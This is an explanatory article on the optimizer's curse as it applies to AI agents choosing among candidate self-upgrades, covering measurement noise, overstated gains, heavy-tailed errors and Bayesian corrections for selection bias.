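# The optimizer's curse when an AI selects among many candidate self-upgrades

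## What is the optimizer's curse, and why does it apply to an AI that upgrades itself?

The optimizer's curse is a statistical result about choosing among options whose values are uncertain. If someone estimates the value of each option and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate, taken alone, is right on average. This happens because the option with the highest estimate is usually both good and overestimated.

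The same thing happens to AI systems that work on improving themselves. An agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks by itself) might draft twenty edits to its own instructions and code, run each edited version on the same 100 test tasks, and keep the version with the highest score. If that version solves seven more tasks than the current one, the agent records a seven-point improvement. Part of that gain is probably luck, which the agent can't expect to repeat on the next hundred tasks.

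Many real systems propose a change to themselves, score it on a limited set of tasks, and keep it if it beats what it would replace. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point to programs that rewrite a language model's instructions, agents that revise their own memory and tools, and searches in which a language model rewrites code.

### What the agent measures

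A self-upgrade is a change that an AI makes, or causes to be made, to its own instructions, tools, code, training procedure or weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). The incumbent is the version now in use, and a candidate is a modified version that the AI has drafted but not adopted. The goal is to learn a candidate's true effect, which is how much better or worse than the incumbent it would do across all the tasks that matter.

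No agent can run all those tasks, so it runs a sample. The selection set is the group of 100 tasks whose scores decide which candidate the agent keeps. A candidate's measured gain is its score on that set minus the incumbent's, and the overstatement is the measured gain minus the true effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends thinking of test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The measured gain of any one candidate is then an unbiased estimate of its true effect, meaning that the errors would average out to zero over many fresh draws of 100 tasks. This holds only if the agent wrote the candidate without having seen the tasks. If the agent reads its failures on the selection set and then patches those particular failures, the estimate is no longer unbiased.

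The comparison is more precise if both versions run on the same tasks. If each ran on a separate set, one might get easier tasks, and the difference in scores would partly reflect that. Suppose the incumbent solves 50 of the 100 tasks and a candidate solves 57. Both solve 41 of them and both fail another 34. Those 75 tasks don't help show which version is better, so the comparison depends on the other 25. The candidate alone solves 16 of these and the incumbent alone solves 9, so the measured gain is (16 − 9)/100, or seven points.

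Suppose the edit has a true effect of zero because it helps the agent as often as it hurts. Each of the 25 disagreements is then like a coin toss that adds or subtracts a point, and the sum of 25 such tosses has a standard deviation of √25, or 5. So the noise, meaning the standard deviation of the chance error in a measured gain, is 5 percentage points. Hu and Tang give the general formula for the variance as (q − Δ²)/n, where q is the share of tasks on which the two versions disagree, Δ is the true effect and n is the number of tasks. With q at 0.25, n at 100 and Δ near zero, the variance is 0.0025 and its square root is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A useless edit would match or beat the seven-point gain about one time in nine.

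The noise depends on how many tasks the two versions disagree on, so the same 100 tasks can measure a small edit more precisely than a large one. If two versions differ on only 4 tasks, the noise is 2 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, gives a case in which two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 items, 18 one way and 17 the other. The true difference would have had to be about 8.3 points for a standard significance test to have about a four-in-five chance of finding it. For 25 disagreements in 100 tasks, the same calculation gives 14 points, and few single edits to a working agent are likely to improve its score that much.

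Twenty-five disagreements is realistic for agents but high for mere changes of wording. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models question by question and derived the rule of thumb that the variance per question of a paired difference is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the share of questions the model gets right. For an agent that solves half its tasks, the variance is 0.25, which again gives noise of 5 points on 100 tasks. The instruction rewrites that Hu and Tang tested had variances of about 0.03 to 0.2, which would mean noise of 1.7 to 4.5 points.

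Some of this noise arises even when the edit changes nothing. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran unchanged coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software repair tasks. Depending on the agent, the gap between its best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The variation persisted at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should in theory always choose the most likely next word. In one case, two runs shared their first 93 tokens (word fragments), then differed in wording and searched different parts of the code, and only one succeeded. Scaled from 500 tasks to 100, and with the variance doubled because a gain compares two runs, the median standard deviation becomes about 4.7 points. An agent that only added a blank line to its own code would therefore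 face almost as much noise when testing the result as the agent in the running example.

To measure a chosen candidate's true gain, the agent needs a held-out set of tasks that it has never used to propose or choose candidates. The candidate was chosen for its results on the selection set, including lucky ones, and that luck does not carry over to the held-out tasks. The held-out gain is therefore an unbiased estimate, but it is still noisy. Even with 600 held-out items, Hu and Tang had a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points on each candidate's effect.

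### Why the highest score is too high on average

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the phenomenon and proved it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their theorem covers any number of options with true values μ and estimates V. If every estimate is unbiased and the decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is on average at least as high as the option's true value.

The proof takes two inequalities, here in the form that Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, uses for students. Let w be the winner, the option with the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is truly best. Then

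V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first step holds because b is truly best, so μ(b) is at least as large as μ(w), and subtracting a larger number leaves less. The second holds because w has the highest estimate, so V(w) is at least V(b). Averaged over the noise, the right-hand side is zero, because chance doesn't affect which option is b and the estimate of b is unbiased. The left-hand side, which is the winner's overstatement, is never smaller than the right, so its average is at least zero. That average is zero only if the truly best option always wins, and positive otherwise.

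The proof does not require the errors to be independent or to follow a bell curve. It also covers an agent that uses the keep-if-better rule, also known as greedy acceptance, which adopts the best-scoring candidate if it scores above the incumbent and otherwise keeps the incumbent. Keeping the incumbent is then one more option, with an estimated gain of zero and a true gain of zero. That estimate is unbiased, so the theorem still applies when this option is added to the list.

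The theorem gives the direction of the error but not its size. To illustrate the size, Smith and Winkler begin with three options that are each worth exactly zero, with independent, normally distributed estimates whose standard deviation is one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a decision maker who picks that option expects to gain 0.85 on average but gains nothing. This gap grows as options are added, but by less each time.

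If measured gains have a noise of 5 points and the errors are independent, the best of three useless edits to the agent would show an average gain of about 4.2 points. In practice the errors are correlated, because the agent compares all three edits with the same incumbent on the same tasks. If the incumbent had a bad run, every edit looks good. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of such correlation with two equally good options, each of which has an even chance of a high or a low estimate. When the estimates are independent, at least one is high 75% of the time, so the winner tends to look too good. If they always move together, the winner's estimate is equally likely to be high or low, and the overstatement averages zero. Self-upgrades lie between these cases. In Hu and Tang's experiments, roughly half of the error variance (40 to 56%) was common to all the candidates in a round. Only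 the rest can affect which candidate wins, so the average gain of 4.2 points falls to about 3.

Three equally good options are also the worst case, because there is no better one to find. Smith and Winkler went on to separate the true values, setting them at −Δ, 0 and +Δ with the noise still at one. The overstatement shrinks as Δ grows, since the best option wins more often on merit. The figures in their 2006 article make it shrink much too fast, owing to an error in the simulation that a reader, Tim Nieman, brought to their attention. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new values:

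| Separation Δ (in standard deviations of noise) | Overstatement, corrected | Overstatement as printed in 2006 | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

The wrong column is still in circulation, for example in Ben-Haim. The difference matters for self-upgrades. Suppose an agent chooses among three edits whose true effects are −5, 0 and +5 points, each measured with independent noise of 5 points. The agent picks the good edit 73% of the time, and the logged score of the winner is 2.7 points too high on average, whereas the 2006 figures imply 1.1. The overstatement falls to around one point only when the edits are about 10 points apart.

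### Where the idea comes from

In 1971, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why the industry had earned so little on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, retells their argument. When several firms estimate the oil under a tract, their estimates scatter around the true amount, and the firm with the highest estimate tends to win the auction. A company's estimates can therefore be right on average over all tracts but too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* later supported this hypothesis with a mathematical model. Capen and his colleagues remarked that a bidder might feel fine after beating two or three rivals but should feel ill after beating fifty. Thaler also describes 48 classroom auctions of jars, each worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13 and the average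 winning bid was $10.01, so the winners overpaid even though the average guess was too low.

In 1984, Harrison and March extended the idea from auctions to decisions in general. They used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between what a decision maker gets and what they had estimated. Smith and Winkler built on their work. Gelman (2026), in the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, recalls that he, Rogard and Lu independently published a closely related analysis of decision trees in 2007, which almost no one noticed. Machine learning researchers now often use "winner's curse" for the whole family of effects, but an agent choosing a self-upgrade has more information than a bidder in an auction. An oil company sees its own estimate but not its rivals', whereas the agent has the scores of all its candidates. Those scores give it much of what it needs to discount the winner's score,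 for instance by the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler proposed.

### Two different harms

Thaler distinguishes two ways a winning bidder can be unlucky. The bidder may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or may make a smaller profit than estimated. Similarly, the self-upgrade an AI selects may make it worse, or may improve it less than estimated.

The milder harm is an inflated report of progress, where the agent adopts an edit that does help but the logged gain is too large. Gelman stresses that the curse itself is this kind of harm. The optimizer need not be making bad decisions, and the mistake is to take the estimate at face value. Among the three edits worth −5, 0 and +5 points, the one with the best score is still the best bet, and an agent that chose it and ignored the size of the measured gain would lose nothing. The inflated number does harm when somebody uses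 it to judge whether the agent is improving and how fast, or to decide whether to pay for another round.

The other harm is a false acceptance, the adoption of a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. The agent itself gets worse, or uses resources without improving. This can happen even with a single candidate. Hu and Tang consider one edit whose true effect is negative and as large as the noise, which in the running example is a loss of 5 points. The edit scores above the incumbent in about 16% of tests. In those tests, its measured gain exceeds its true effect by an average of 1.53 times the noise, or 7.6 points, so the log records an average improvement of 2.6 points while performance falls by 5. The other 84% of tests, in which the edit did badly, do not appear in the list of adopted changes.

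How often this happens depends on what the agent proposes. If most of its edits are improvements, luck mainly exaggerates real gains, but if most do harm, a larger share of the edits that pass will have passed by luck. Hu and Tang saw both harms when a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote its own instructions, which were already competent, with a selection set of only 16 items. They ran each task four times. On sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, the measured gain over whole runs averaged 12.5 points, while accuracy on the held-out items fell by an average of 2.2 points, which may be due to chance. On sorting bank customers' queries, the measured gain averaged 14.1 points, while average held-out accuracy did not change.

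## How fast does the overstatement grow as the search widens?

The overstatement grows without limit as an agent tests more candidates, but it grows slowly if the errors follow a bell curve. In the running example, the best of 100 useless edits shows an average gain of 12.5 points, and the best of 10,000 shows an average of 19.3. When some edits really are better than others, part of the winner's measured gain is real, and under the same bell-curve assumptions that fraction stays the same as the search widens. This pattern fails when the errors have heavy tails, and a wide search can then select a worse edit than a narrow one.

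### If no candidate is better than another

Suppose every edit has a true effect of zero, and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation e. The winner's measured gain is then pure error and averages e × κ(K), where K is the search breadth (the number of candidates) and κ(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

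To find this maximum, Ben-Haim starts from the fact that the largest of K draws lies below a value v only if all K draws do. If a single draw lies below v with probability Φ(v), all K do with probability Φ(v)^K, and κ(K) is the mean of that distribution. For two draws, it is 1/√π, or about 0.56. No simple formula exists for general K, but a computer can calculate the mean numerically, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a guide to the available methods, tabulates it up to K = 200. For wider searches, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation (0.2069 ln ln K + 0.942)⁴, which holds up to 100 million draws.

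| Search breadth K | κ(K) | √(2 ln K) | Overstatement with e = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 16.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 19.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 24.3 |

The overstatement grows slowly because larger lucky gains are much rarer. A useless edit appears to gain 10 points or more about once in 44 tests, 15 points or more once in 740, and 20 points or more once in 31,600. So the agent needs about 17 times as many edits to reach 15 points as to reach 10, and another 43 times as many to reach 20. The winner's measured gain also varies little from one search to the next. With 100 useless edits, it falls between 9 and 17 points in about 94% of searches, so a search this wide will nearly always find something that looks like a large improvement.

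The third column of the table is a common shortcut for κ(K), and it is too high throughout. A normal draw exceeds a large value x with a probability of about exp(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)). The best of K draws usually lands near the height that one draw in K exceeds, so setting this probability equal to 1/K and solving for x gives an estimate of κ(K). Ignoring the denominator gives the shortcut, √(2 ln K). Keeping it gives x² ≈ 2 ln K − ln(2 ln K) − ln(2π), an expression that also appears in a theorem on normal errors in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). The two subtracted terms come to 3.4 out of 4.6 for 10 candidates, and 5.2 out of 27.6 for a million. The shortcut is 39% too high at K = 10 and still 8% too high at a million, but it correctly shows that κ(K) grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of candidates.

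### If the candidates differ

An agent searches because it expects some edits to be better than others. Hu and Tang model this variation by drawing the true effects from a normal distribution with mean μ, the average effect of the edits the agent proposes, and standard deviation s, the true spread. Each measured gain is the true effect plus an error, and for now the errors are independent across candidates. Their first proposition, derived in three steps, gives the winner's real and apparent advantage.

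First, the measured gains are themselves normal draws. True effect and error are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the measured gains is √(s² + e²). The winner is the largest of K such draws, so its measured advantage over the average candidate is, on average,

√(s² + e²) × κ(K).

With normal distributions, a candidate's expected true effect rises linearly with its measured gain, m. The slope is the covariance of true effect and measured gain divided by the variance of measured gain, which equals s²/(s² + e²), the reliability h². The candidate's expected true effect is therefore μ + h²(m − μ).

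Finally, the agent chooses by looking at measured gains alone, so the same line applies to the winner. The share h² of its measured advantage is real, and the rest is overstatement:

real advantage = s² × κ(K)/√(s² + e²)

overstatement = e² × κ(K)/√(s² + e²).

If s is zero, the overstatement is again e × κ(K). Animal breeders have long used the same relation, and the symbol h² comes from their field. A breeder who keeps only the heaviest animals can expect their offspring to inherit the heritable part of the extra weight.

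Both expressions contain κ(K) as a factor, so their ratio, s²/e², does not depend on the number of candidates. The same share of the winner's advantage is real whether the search covers 10 candidates or a million. A wider search increases the log's overstatement in points, but on average it still finds a better edit.

That share can be very small. Suppose the agent's edits are minor and their true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, with the noise still at 5. The reliability is then 1/26, so each point of measured advantage reflects, on average, about 0.04 points of true advantage. The table shows the winner's average gain, first for an agent whose average edit is harmless and then for one whose average edit lowers performance by 3 points.

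| Search breadth K | Measured, average edit 0 | True, average edit 0 | Measured, average edit −3 | True, average edit −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +7.8 | +0.3 | +4.8 | −2.7 |
| 100 | +12.8 | +0.5 | +9.8 | −2.5 |
| 1,000 | +16.5 | +0.6 | +13.5 | −2.4 |
| 10,000 | +19.6 | +0.8 | +16.6 | −2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | +24.8 | +1.0 | +21.8 | −2.0 |

When the average edit does no harm, going from 100 to 10,000 candidates raises the winner's measured gain by about 7 points but its real gain by only about a quarter of a point. The agent might do better to use the extra tests to measure fewer edits more precisely. If the edits' true effects varied as much as the noise, with s also at 5, half of the winner's measured advantage would be real. The winner among 100 candidates would then have a measured gain of 17.7 points and a real gain of 8.9.

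The last two columns describe an agent that has become hard to improve, which is realistic because the average rewrite after the first was harmful in every setting that Hu and Tang measured. The best of 100 edits then appears to gain 9.8 points but actually loses about 2.5. The overstatement is still 12.3 points because a lower average shifts the measured and true effects equally. But the keep-if-better rule no longer protects the agent. A single such edit scores above the incumbent in about 28% of tests, the best of 10 does so in 96% of searches, and the best of 100 does so practically always. About 99.5% of the edits that win among 100 are harmful. Hu and Tang prove more generally that when all candidates are equally harmful, the chance of adopting one rises with the number tested.

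The winners' average true effect rises with K, so a wide enough search would eventually find winners that help. In this example, the average stays below zero until the agent has tested more than 10⁵⁰ edits, although 1,000 would be enough if the measurements had no error.

To check the proposition against real rewrites, Hu and Tang split their held-out items in two, chose the best rewrite of each round on one part and measured it on the other. They repeated this in nine settings, using 8 to 256 items to choose the rewrite. The model's prediction of the real share was off by an average of 0.064 on a scale from zero to one. The error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution of true effects with the one they had observed. The normal version was too optimistic where a few rewrites were catastrophic, because such failures increase the true spread, and therefore the calculated reliability,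 without giving the agent better candidates to find.

### Correlated candidates

So far we have assumed that each candidate's error is independent. In practice, roughly half of the error variance is common to all candidates and doesn't affect which one wins. On fresh tasks this common error averages out to zero, so the formulas still hold if e stands only for the noise specific to each candidate. If that noise makes up half of the variance, e falls from 5 points to 3.5. With a true spread of 1 point and a harmless average edit, the winner among 100 candidates then has a measured gain of 9.2 points instead of 12.8, and a true gain of 0.7 instead of 0.5. The common error can still easily add or subtract 3 or 4 points in any single log. It also stops averaging out once the agent reuses its tasks, because the incumbent has then won on those same tasks.

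Candidates can also behave alike. Suppose the 100 edits are ten ideas in ten wordings each, and all wordings of an idea succeed and fail on the same tasks. The agent then has only 10 distinct candidates, and the winner's measured gain is 7.8 points, of which 0.3 are real. The extra wordings require more tests without increasing either the overstatement or the real improvement.

Wordings seldom behave so identically, though, and even an unchanged agent scores differently from run to run. The median variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found would be about 3.4 points on 100 tasks. If an agent ran one unchanged version of itself 100 times and kept the best score, that score would be about 8.4 points above the version's average. So the number of candidates in a log can be a poor guide to the luck in the winning score, because near-copies may add almost no luck or almost as much as new ideas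 would, depending on how they behave.

### Unequal noise

The formulas also assume the test measures all candidates equally precisely. But an edit that changes the outcome of only 4 tasks has a noise of 2 points, while one that changes 25 has a noise of 5. Suppose the agent tests 50 edits of each kind and all 100 are useless. The best small edit will appear to gain about 4.5 points and the best large one about 11.2. A large edit will therefore win about 999 searches out of 1,000, only because the test measures large edits less precisely.

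The same thing happens when an agent saves money by testing some candidates on fewer tasks and then ranks all the scores together. If the two versions disagree on a quarter of the tasks, the score of an edit tested on only 10 tasks has a noise of about 16 points. When 10 such edits are ranked with 90 fully tested ones, one of the 10 will come first about nine times in ten, even if all 100 are useless.

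Using an average noise level also underestimates the overstatement. For the 50 small and 50 large edits, the root-mean-square noise is 3.8 points, which predicts an overstatement of 9.5 points, but the actual overstatement is 11.2. The gap grows as the search widens because the noisiest candidates increasingly determine the maximum.

### Errors with heavy tails

Normal errors are so rarely very large that even a million tries add little to the overstatement. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. One important kind is the power law, in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/xᵃ for some exponent a. The value that one draw in K exceeds is then proportional to K^(1/a), and the maximum of K draws grows at the same rate.

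El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through an example in which a is 2.5, so the maximum grows as K^0.4. Testing 100 times as many candidates then multiplies the largest error by about 6, whereas with normal errors it grows by about half. The largest of 100 such errors averages 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 averages 39, compared with 2.5 and 3.9 for normal errors. For any distribution with a finite standard deviation, the largest of K independent draws can average at most (K − 1)/√(2K − 1) standard deviations above the mean, which is about 7 at K = 100 and 71 at K = 10,000.

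Heavy-tailed errors also affect how good the selected upgrade is, as Thomas and Kwa (2023) explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. With normal distributions, an extremely high score most likely comes from a combination of merit and luck, because a very large amount of either alone is disproportionately rare. With heavy-tailed errors, it most likely comes from a single enormous error and requires little merit, so the candidate with the top score may be no better than average.

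*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, under four conditions, the average true value of the candidates that reach a required score falls back to the average of all candidates as that score rises without limit, so extreme selection is no better than picking at random. The error must be independent of the true value, and the true value must have a finite average. The error must also be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Finally, for large x, the chance that a true value exceeds x must be smaller than the chance that an error does by more than a factor of x.

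For an illustration, suppose that the agent's score has no ceiling, as with trading profits. True effects are normal with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 as before. But they now follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails fall as a power law with exponent 3. An edit that scores +5 is worth about +0.4 on average, while one that scores +25 is worth only about +0.15. The winner's average true effect therefore shrinks as the search widens:

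| Search breadth K | True gain of winner, normal errors | True gain of winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

An agent with these errors would do best to stop after about ten candidates. It could not learn this from its own log, because the winning score keeps rising as the search widens.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that harder selection can raise the average true value without limit. This happens when the true values have no upper bound and the errors are independent of them, with a tail that falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does. Errors with an exactly exponential tail are an intermediate case. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis, where the true value cannot exceed a maximum, selecting on a score with such errors helps at first and then stops making any difference. Searching widely helps when the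 true values, rather than the errors, have a heavy tail. If a few edits are great breakthroughs and the errors are modest, an extreme score most likely comes from a breakthrough.

Independence is the weakest of these conditions, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, the true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for candidates whose true value is between −1 and 1, and no error for the rest. Every estimate is unbiased and every error is light-tailed, yet harder selection does not lead to ever better candidates. Very high scores come almost entirely from the mediocre candidates, because only their scores can be inflated by error. The paper says the average true value approaches 0, but the limit should be 1, since the mediocre candidates closest to 1 need the least error to reach a high score. Either limit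 is finite, whereas independent errors of the same size would let the average grow without bound. This is another case of unequal noise, here concentrated on candidates that aren't very good.

The kind of error an agent faces depends on how it scores candidates. If the score is the number of tasks passed out of 100, no edit can gain more than 50 points over an incumbent that already solves half of them. The total error is then a sum of many small errors, which is close to normal, so the figures for normal errors are a good guide. Scores such as profit have no such ceiling. Some systems use a reward model, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two reward models on tens of thousands of texts and found mostly light tails, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They didn't measure the errors, so this is only indirect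 evidence that the errors are light-tailed.

Heavy tails can also come from a mistake in the test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a search through 100,000 settings of an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The score they used to choose a setting underestimated how strongly users get hooked on what they have already seen, but it still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true value. The best setting had a true value of 56,539. The setting with the highest score had a score of 61,099 but a true value of only 986.

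## Does the curse change which upgrade is chosen, or only how good it looks?

If the agent measures all its candidates equally precisely and has no reason to expect more of one than of another, the one with the highest score also has the highest expected gain, and the curse only inflates the reported gain. But the curse can lead to a worse choice when some candidates are measured more precisely than others, when the agent must decide whether to replace its current version at all, or when it must decide how much to spend on the upgrade.

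### When only the ranking matters

If the agent uses its scores only to rank the candidates, an inflated score can seem harmless. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay about Smith and Winkler's result, argues that correcting the estimates will usually leave the same option ranked first.

Under simple assumptions the reader is right. A prior is the distribution of true effects the agent expects before it sees a candidate's score. If the prior is normal with mean μ and spread s, and the noise is independent, then by the earlier formula the expected true effect of a candidate with measured gain m, called its posterior mean, is μ + h²(m − μ).

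The reliability h², or s²/(s² + e²), is the same positive number for every candidate, so a higher score always means a higher posterior mean. With μ at 0, s at 1 point and e at 5, an edit that scores +7 is worth 0.27 points on average and one that scores +5 is worth 0.19. The correction shrinks both scores but doesn't change their order. An error common to all the candidates doesn't change the order either, nor does a wrong prior if the agent applies the same one to every candidate.

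### Candidates measured with unequal precision

Suppose the agent tests edit A on 100 tasks and edit B on 400, with the same prior as before. Each edit's results differ from the incumbent's on about a quarter of its tasks.

| Edit | Tasks | Measured gain | Noise | Reliability | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | +7 | 5 | 0.04 | +0.27 |
| B | 400 | +4 | 2.5 | 0.14 | +0.55 |

A has the higher score, but B is the better choice. A would need a measured gain of more than 14 points to overtake B. This result depends on the prior. If the true effects had a spread of more than 4.3 points, large real gains would be common enough to make A the better choice.

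Whether the curse changes the choice depends on the ratio of the spread in true effects to the noise in scores. Small edits have less noise than large ones on the same tasks, but their true effects probably vary less too. If the spread and the noise shrink in proportion, scores for small and large edits are equally reliable, and ranking the edits by score works if the average effect is zero.

Another comment on the same essay gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and its label is exact. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest label is 60. Anyone who takes the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than the box labeled 50 holds.

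Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank the options by posterior mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that this removes the average disappointment. The agent picks a candidate based on the scores. Given those scores, the average true effect of any candidate is, by definition, its posterior mean. The average difference between the winner's true effect and its posterior mean is therefore zero for every set of scores, and so zero overall.

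If the prior is right, choosing the candidate with the highest posterior mean does at least as well on average as choosing the one with the highest score. Under either rule, the chosen candidate's average true effect equals its average posterior mean, and the first rule always chooses the candidate with the highest posterior mean. It does better on average if the two rules sometimes choose different candidates.

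This all assumes the agent knows how precise each measurement is. If it doesn't, a very high score can be a bad sign. *A normative theory of luck* describes a model by Denrell and Liu (2012) in which the most successful performers owe their results to settings where early luck builds on itself, so exceptional success can indicate lower merit. Something similar could happen if an agent tested half its edits on 400 tasks and half on only 25, which gives noise of 2.5 and 10 points, and did not record which was which. With the same prior, the true gain would average 0.32 points for an edit that scores +5 but only 0.11 for one that scores +10, because the +10 almost certainly came from the 25-task test.

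### Whether to replace the incumbent

Even with equal noise, the agent must compare the best candidate with the incumbent, whose gain over itself is exactly zero. Adoption pays on average if the candidate's posterior mean is above zero. Setting μ + h²(m − μ) > 0 and solving for m gives

m > μ − μ/h² = −μe²/s².

Hu and Tang derive this threshold as the best rule for a single round with independent noise and a known prior. The keep-if-better rule uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if the average proposal neither helps nor harms. With noise of 5 points, the thresholds are:

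| Average true effect μ | Spread s = 1 | Spread s = 3 | Spread s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −25 | −2.8 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +25 | +2.8 | +1 |
| −3 | +75 | +8.3 | +3 |

If the average edit lowers the true score by 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, an edit must score at least 75 points above the incumbent to be worth adopting. An edit that disagrees with the incumbent on 25 of 100 tasks can gain at most 25 points, so the agent should reject every edit. Only about one such edit in 740 helps, and the test is too noisy to identify it. An agent whose proposals are good on average should adopt even some edits that scored slightly below the incumbent.

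In Hu and Tang's experiments, most agents were in the lower half of this table. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting, and the average effect was between −0.2 and −13.5 points. But a rule based on posterior means did not beat the keep-if-better rule over whole runs.

If part of the noise is common to all the candidates, the agent must also account for the round's average, since a high average probably means the incumbent had a bad run. If half the noise variance is common, with μ at −3 and s at 1, an edit has to beat its round's average by about 40 points, but the best of 100 typically beats that average by about 9.

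The figure of 75 also depends on the normal prior. Suppose one edit in a hundred gains 15 points and all the others lose 3. The average effect is then −2.8 points, almost as bad as before, but an edit is worth adopting once it scores about +10. The formula for a normal prior would put the threshold at +22. So an agent that makes rare breakthroughs should accept some edits that an agent without them should reject, even if the effects of both agents' edits have the same average and spread.

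### Why accepted edits are overstated even more

The adoption decision also increases the overstatement when most proposals do harm. An edit whose true effect is −e scores above the incumbent only when its error exceeds e. If e is one standard deviation of the noise and errors are normal, the errors that exceed it average φ(1)/(1 − Φ(1)) = 0.242/0.159 standard deviations, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. This gives the earlier figure of 1.53 times the noise.

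With noise of 5 points, an edit that makes the system 5 points better passes 84% of the time, and its passing scores are on average 1.4 points too high. That average error rises to 4.0 points for an edit with no effect, 7.6 for one that makes the system 5 points worse, and 11.9 for one that makes it 10 points worse, because a worse edit needs more luck to pass. *A Proposal for Informative Default Priors Scaled by the Standard Error* (van Zwet and Gelman, 2022) describes the same pattern in research results, where estimates exaggerate the size of effects, especially weak ones, and do so more among statistically significant results.

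Posterior means need no extra correction for selection bias, because whether an edit passes depends only on scores that the posterior mean already takes into account. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) calls them immune to selection bias for this reason. With μ at −3 and s at 1, single edits that pass the keep-if-better rule have an average measured gain of 3.2 points. Their posterior means and true effects both average −2.8.

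### How much to stake on the upgrade

Adopting an edit usually takes resources, such as computing time, a new round of safety checks or retraining a model. Suppose the same resources could produce a guaranteed improvement of half a point elsewhere. Both A and B seem much better than that alternative on their raw scores, but on posterior means B is only slightly better, at 0.55, and A is worse, at 0.27.

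The agent can make the same mistake when it plans ahead. If it records a gain of 7 points and budgets for ten more rounds on that basis, it may spend far more than the improvements are worth, even if it picks the best available edit every time. The reader who doubted that the correction would often change the choice agreed that it helps people budget.

### Where the prior comes from

An agent can estimate the prior from its past upgrades, which is called empirical Bayes. The variance of the measured gains is s² + e², so the agent can subtract the known noise variance e² to estimate s², the variance of the true gains. Hu and Tang tested a version of this on loops with 256 selection tasks, using the scores on only 16 of them. The correction reduced the gap between the winners' average measured advantage and their average on held-out tasks from 5.0 points to 0.6.

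Those are averages over many runs, and the estimate from a single run is much less reliable. Suppose an agent has tested 100 edits with a true spread of 1 point and independent noise of 5. The variance of the measured gains should be 26, but a sample of 100 estimates it with a standard error of about 3.7. The agent's estimate of s² is therefore 1 plus or minus 3.7, so it can't tell whether the edits' true effects differ. Cutting the standard error to 0.5 would take about 5,400 edits. The average effect μ is also hard to learn from one round, because any error common to all the candidates shifts their average score too.

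Tweedie's formula avoids having to assume a normal prior. According to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), Robbins first reported it in 1956. If f(m) is the density of measured gains across all candidates and the noise is normal, the posterior mean is

m + e² × (the slope of log f at m).

With a normal prior, that slope is −(m − μ)/(s² + e²), and the formula reduces to the one above. For a measured gain of +7, with μ at 0, s at 1 and e at 5, the slope is −7/26 and the correction is −6.7 points, which leaves an estimated gain of 0.27. The correction is large where the density falls steeply, because a high score there most likely belongs to one of the many mediocre candidates that scored well by chance. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, a paper on genetic studies, calls it amazing that the formula works without knowledge of the prior.

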